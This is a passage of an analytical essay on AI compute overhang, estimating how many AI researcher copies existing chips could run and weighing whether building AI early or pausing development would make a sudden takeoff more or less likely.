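But their reasoning also depends on the first human-level AI needing a lot of computing power to run, and language models take far more computing power to train than to run. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, another online supplement to their book. When a training run ends, the chips it used can run copies of the finished model.

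A developer that uses all its chips for training would still end up with an overhang, because the same chips could then run many copies of the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, while writing a token takes about 2. A cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in three months could therefore write about 90 trillion tokens in the next three months, or a trillion a day, if it used its chips as efficiently. (The number of parameters cancels out.) At 500,000 tokens for a day of research, that is enough for 2 million AI researchers. Chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text, so the real figure might be a few hundred thousand.

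### How many AI workers could existing chips run?

Chan and colleagues got their figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing the 10¹³ tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 a researcher would need. Their range is wide because they allow the tokens needed per researcher to be ten times higher or lower. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. First, the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so those chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus some extra for business customers, that came to about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median estimate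 was 19 trillion.

It is harder to say how many tokens make up a day's work.

| Basis for the comparison | One company's daily capacity | One worker's needs | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Speed of human thought, at 380 words a minute | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
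| Software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
| Arithmetic in a human brain | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the middle two rows into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The bottom row's estimate of 100,000 comes from an older method, which divides a company's compute by the brain's. It is far lower because a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use nearly 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, while GPT-5 can write 500,000 tokens with roughly 10¹⁷. If AI turns out to need as much computation as a brain to do a researcher's job, the lower estimate is the better one.

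Every row except the bottom one assumes that an AI system good enough to replace an expert will need about as much compute to run as current models, but it may need more. If it needs ten times the compute per token and ten times as many tokens, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million falls to 200,000. That is still many times the research staff of any AI company, so the conclusion that one company could run a very large workforce holds even if the inputs are far off.

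The length of the text each worker has to keep in context also matters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how quickly 3.4 million of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The last column below divides Epoch AI's results by Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens.

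| Text read before each 1,000 tokens of output | Tokens per second, all GPUs together | Researchers at 500,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 86 million |

Going from short documents to long ones cuts the workforce 40-fold. Research tends to involve long documents, large programs and records of earlier experiments, so the lower rows are more realistic. But the bottom row may understate the workforce, because Epoch AI assumed that each request is processed from scratch. An agent that keeps its intermediate results between steps doesn't have to process everything again.

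### Copies on scattered chips

At 40 tokens a second, one copy working round the clock writes about 3.5 million tokens a day, or seven days' work for a human researcher by Chan and colleagues' measure. OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day, equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, would therefore come from about 3 million copies. With twice as many chips, the company could run 6 million copies, but each would still write 40 tokens a second. An overhang of ordinary GPUs adds workers without speeding up any of them. Tests with teams of agents suggest that a larger team speeds up research much less than its size would imply.

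Those copies could run almost anywhere. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and one rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has at least 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. Each rack could by itself run roughly 300 copies of the model reading long documents, or more than 10,000 reading short ones. The racks could be on different continents, since copies working on separate tasks rarely need to exchange much data.

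Training is different, because the chips in a large run have to share results at every update. A developer that suddenly gained access to thousands of scattered racks could run a huge AI workforce on them within days. But it would still need a big, closely linked cluster to train a much larger model, and the new workforce would have to share time on that cluster for any experiments that needed it.

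Home computers would add much less than one might expect from how many there are. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold about a twentieth of Kimi K2.6, so running the model would take a chain of 21 cards. If each link over the internet takes 20 milliseconds, a token takes 0.4 seconds, and the model writes more slowly than a person talks. The cards could work on many texts at once to raise their total output, but AI researchers that slow would add little to a fast takeoff. The spare hardware that matters for large models is therefore mostly in data centres.

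### From spare chips to scarce ones

The AI boom started with an overhang. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes the resources available before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Factories were already making nearly 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were available in digital form, and most office work already happened on computers. Newman says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but he also says that it doubles every seven months, which would make the growth less than 200-fold. Either way, the industry could grow that fast because it was taking over existing factories.

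By 2026 the spare capacity had largely gone. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that frontier laboratories said in the spring that they might have bought too little compute. A few months earlier, people had been worrying about a bubble. Newman reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100s had been falling but began to rise sharply because customers wanted every chip they could get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in GPU rental prices at about 30%. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times, when some of its chips were presumably less busy.

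The main cause is AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. Its demand figures are rough because they mix small models with large ones. Supply has grown somewhat faster since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even 4.6-fold is well below tenfold, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said the same month that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

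Scarcity doesn't rule out an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, which requires only that owners can divert their hardware. Chips that now answer customers' questions could run AI researchers instead. At GPT-5.5's price of about $30 per million tokens, writing 500,000 tokens costs $15, and reading long documents adds to that. If an AI system could do a day of expert research, that work would be worth far more than most of what customers now do with the same chips.

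How much compute a company could gain by diverting chips to research depends on whose chips they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and doing research and development, so turning away every customer would have only doubled its research compute. Turning customers away would also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, or about $120 million a day, and in the third quarter it spent nearly $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure. A company with plenty of cash could give up that income for weeks, but probably not for years.

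A developer could gain more compute from other companies' chips, but it would have to rent or buy them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking over the rest would have multiplied its compute by seven to ten. The five leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the remainder ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

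This reserve is shrinking, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could expand only as fast as the world makes chips. On these numbers, an overhang would be largest if powerful AI arrived soon. Shulman and Sandberg expected the opposite, because they assumed that hardware would accumulate unused while researchers looked for the right software. Instead, AI companies found profitable uses for imperfect software and bought the hardware to run it.

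The shift of chips to AI researchers is also gradual. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. Agents take over more of the work as they become capable of it, so a company won't necessarily go from no AI researchers to 20 million on the day a better model is ready. A sudden jump would require a model that crossed some important threshold while the company was still using most of its compute for something else.

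### Larger training runs and cheaper copies

A developer might also use spare hardware to train a bigger model. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, ten times as much as the largest known training run. Ordinary links between H100s would still allow efficient training at that size. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about 17 months.

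That would be a big step, but the run would still take months. The owner would also have to clear the site of other work. SpaceX, which runs Colossus 2, has been renting some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

Better algorithms could create an overhang even if the first powerful systems were too expensive to copy widely. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If costs kept falling at that rate, a company that could afford only 1,000 copies of the first AI system able to do all its research could afford 13,000 a year later and about 170,000 after two years on the same budget. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. Better software and lower profit margins account for the rest, which is nearly ninefold a year.

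Nobody can measure this kind of overhang in advance, because it depends on undiscovered algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares think the overhang is large. They compare a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb.

### The case for building AI early

If unused hardware makes a takeoff dangerous, it might be safer to build powerful AI before much hardware piles up. The smartest systems would then always need a sizeable share of the world's computing power, so no single discovery could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of very fast ones. Society would have more time to adapt to each improvement. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this in 2023 as a reason to move quickly.

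They think it is a bad argument, partly because intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but it happened too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI system that needed a large fraction of the world's chips might be smart enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. These could soon support a thousand smarter systems thinking thousands of times faster than people.

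If the first powerful AI found much better algorithms, it would create a hardware overhang itself, so keeping hardware fully occupied beforehand would not prevent a sudden takeoff. Better algorithms could take effect quickly, while new chip designs would have to be manufactured first. Running an AI thousands of times faster would also take much more than extra GPUs. But a large increase in the number of copies would be dangerous even without that speed-up, and current models already write faster than people talk.

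Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a gradual takeoff doesn't solve the main problem, which is that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably care about what its designers want. Research on this takes time, and some of it has to happen in sequence, so building AI sooner leaves researchers fewer years to do it. Someone who favours building early could reply that researchers learn more in a year with powerful models than in a year without them. Whether building early is better then depends on how much of the safety work needs the newest systems.

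Their last criticism is that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which they say showed that his reason was hollow. Building more hardware does weaken his argument, because every chip that now serves customers could later run an AI researcher. It doesn't contradict the argument outright, because chips used immediately for the best models don't sit idle.

### Does a pause store up a jump?

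The same concern comes up in debates about pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on improving AI while hardware continues to get better. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with much more compute than before. According to the post, safety researchers would then have less time to study each new level of ability, and society would have less time to get used to it. If a pause were sure to end this way, it might be better not to pause and to hope that limited compute kept progress smooth.

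The post assesses how likely this was by looking for similar cases in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel, and reports none. Comments on LessWrong's copy of the post raised a possible exception. Treaties limited the building of warships between the world wars, and figures for total tonnage seem to show the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, catching up afterwards. The figures don't show this for other great powers. Even the American case is hard to interpret, because a country preparing for a world war would have built ships quickly anyway.

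A reader on AI Impacts' blog suggested that AI, unlike most technologies, may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops.

Current growth rates give a rough idea of how much spare hardware could accumulate during a pause. The table compares the largest training run possible after the pause with one just before it.

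| Length of pause | With no pause (5× a year) | After the pause, with the same budget and better chips (1.49× a year) | After the pause, with the same share of all AI chips (2.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5× | 1.5× | 2.5× |
| 2 years | 25× | 2.2× | 6.3× |
| 5 years | 3,100× | 7.3× | 98× |

The last column assumes that the world's total stock of AI computing power grows as fast as sales do now. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the total's growth since 2022 higher, at about 3.3-fold a year, but the total can't keep growing faster than sales for long.

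A five-year pause could therefore end with a jump of 7-fold to 98-fold. The larger jump equals nearly three years of growth at the current rate, so several generations of models would arrive at once. Training runs would still be about two years behind where they would have been without the pause. With the smaller jump, they would be almost four years behind.

The 98-fold figure is probably much too high. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, spending has to grow by about two-thirds a year, or 13-fold in five years. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so it would reach about $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of today's world output. Investors would have little reason to spend that much on chips for models that weren't allowed to improve.

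A single enormous training run would also take time to set up. A run 98 times as large as Grok 4's would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice what ordinary H100 links could handle efficiently in three months. Newer links would help only if companies had already built data centres suited to such a run. During a ban they might prefer smaller sites close to their customers, and a new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

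Assumptions about the growth of training compute and about chip sales during a pause matter as much as assumptions about hardware growth. Even without a pause, training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI expects growth to slow once the leading companies use most of the world's chips. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year and chip sales continued through the pause, the first training runs afterwards could be as large as they would have been without one.

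Lost progress in algorithms could offset some of the effect of spare hardware. Algorithms have recently been improving about threefold a year, which would compound to about 240-fold over five years. If the ban stopped that work too, developers would return to more hardware but old methods. Some improvement would probably continue, because researchers can test many ideas on models too small for a ban to cover, and people in other fields would keep inventing useful techniques. Automated researchers might also recover the lost progress faster than people could have made it.

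A pause would build up less spare hardware if it also limited chip production. In 2010, Sandberg listed a similar measure, deliberately slowing Moore's law, among the ways to prepare for a late breakthrough, but he asked who would want to do it. Limits on chips are easier to imagine now that so few companies make the most advanced ones, but they would also hold back all the other work that uses those chips.
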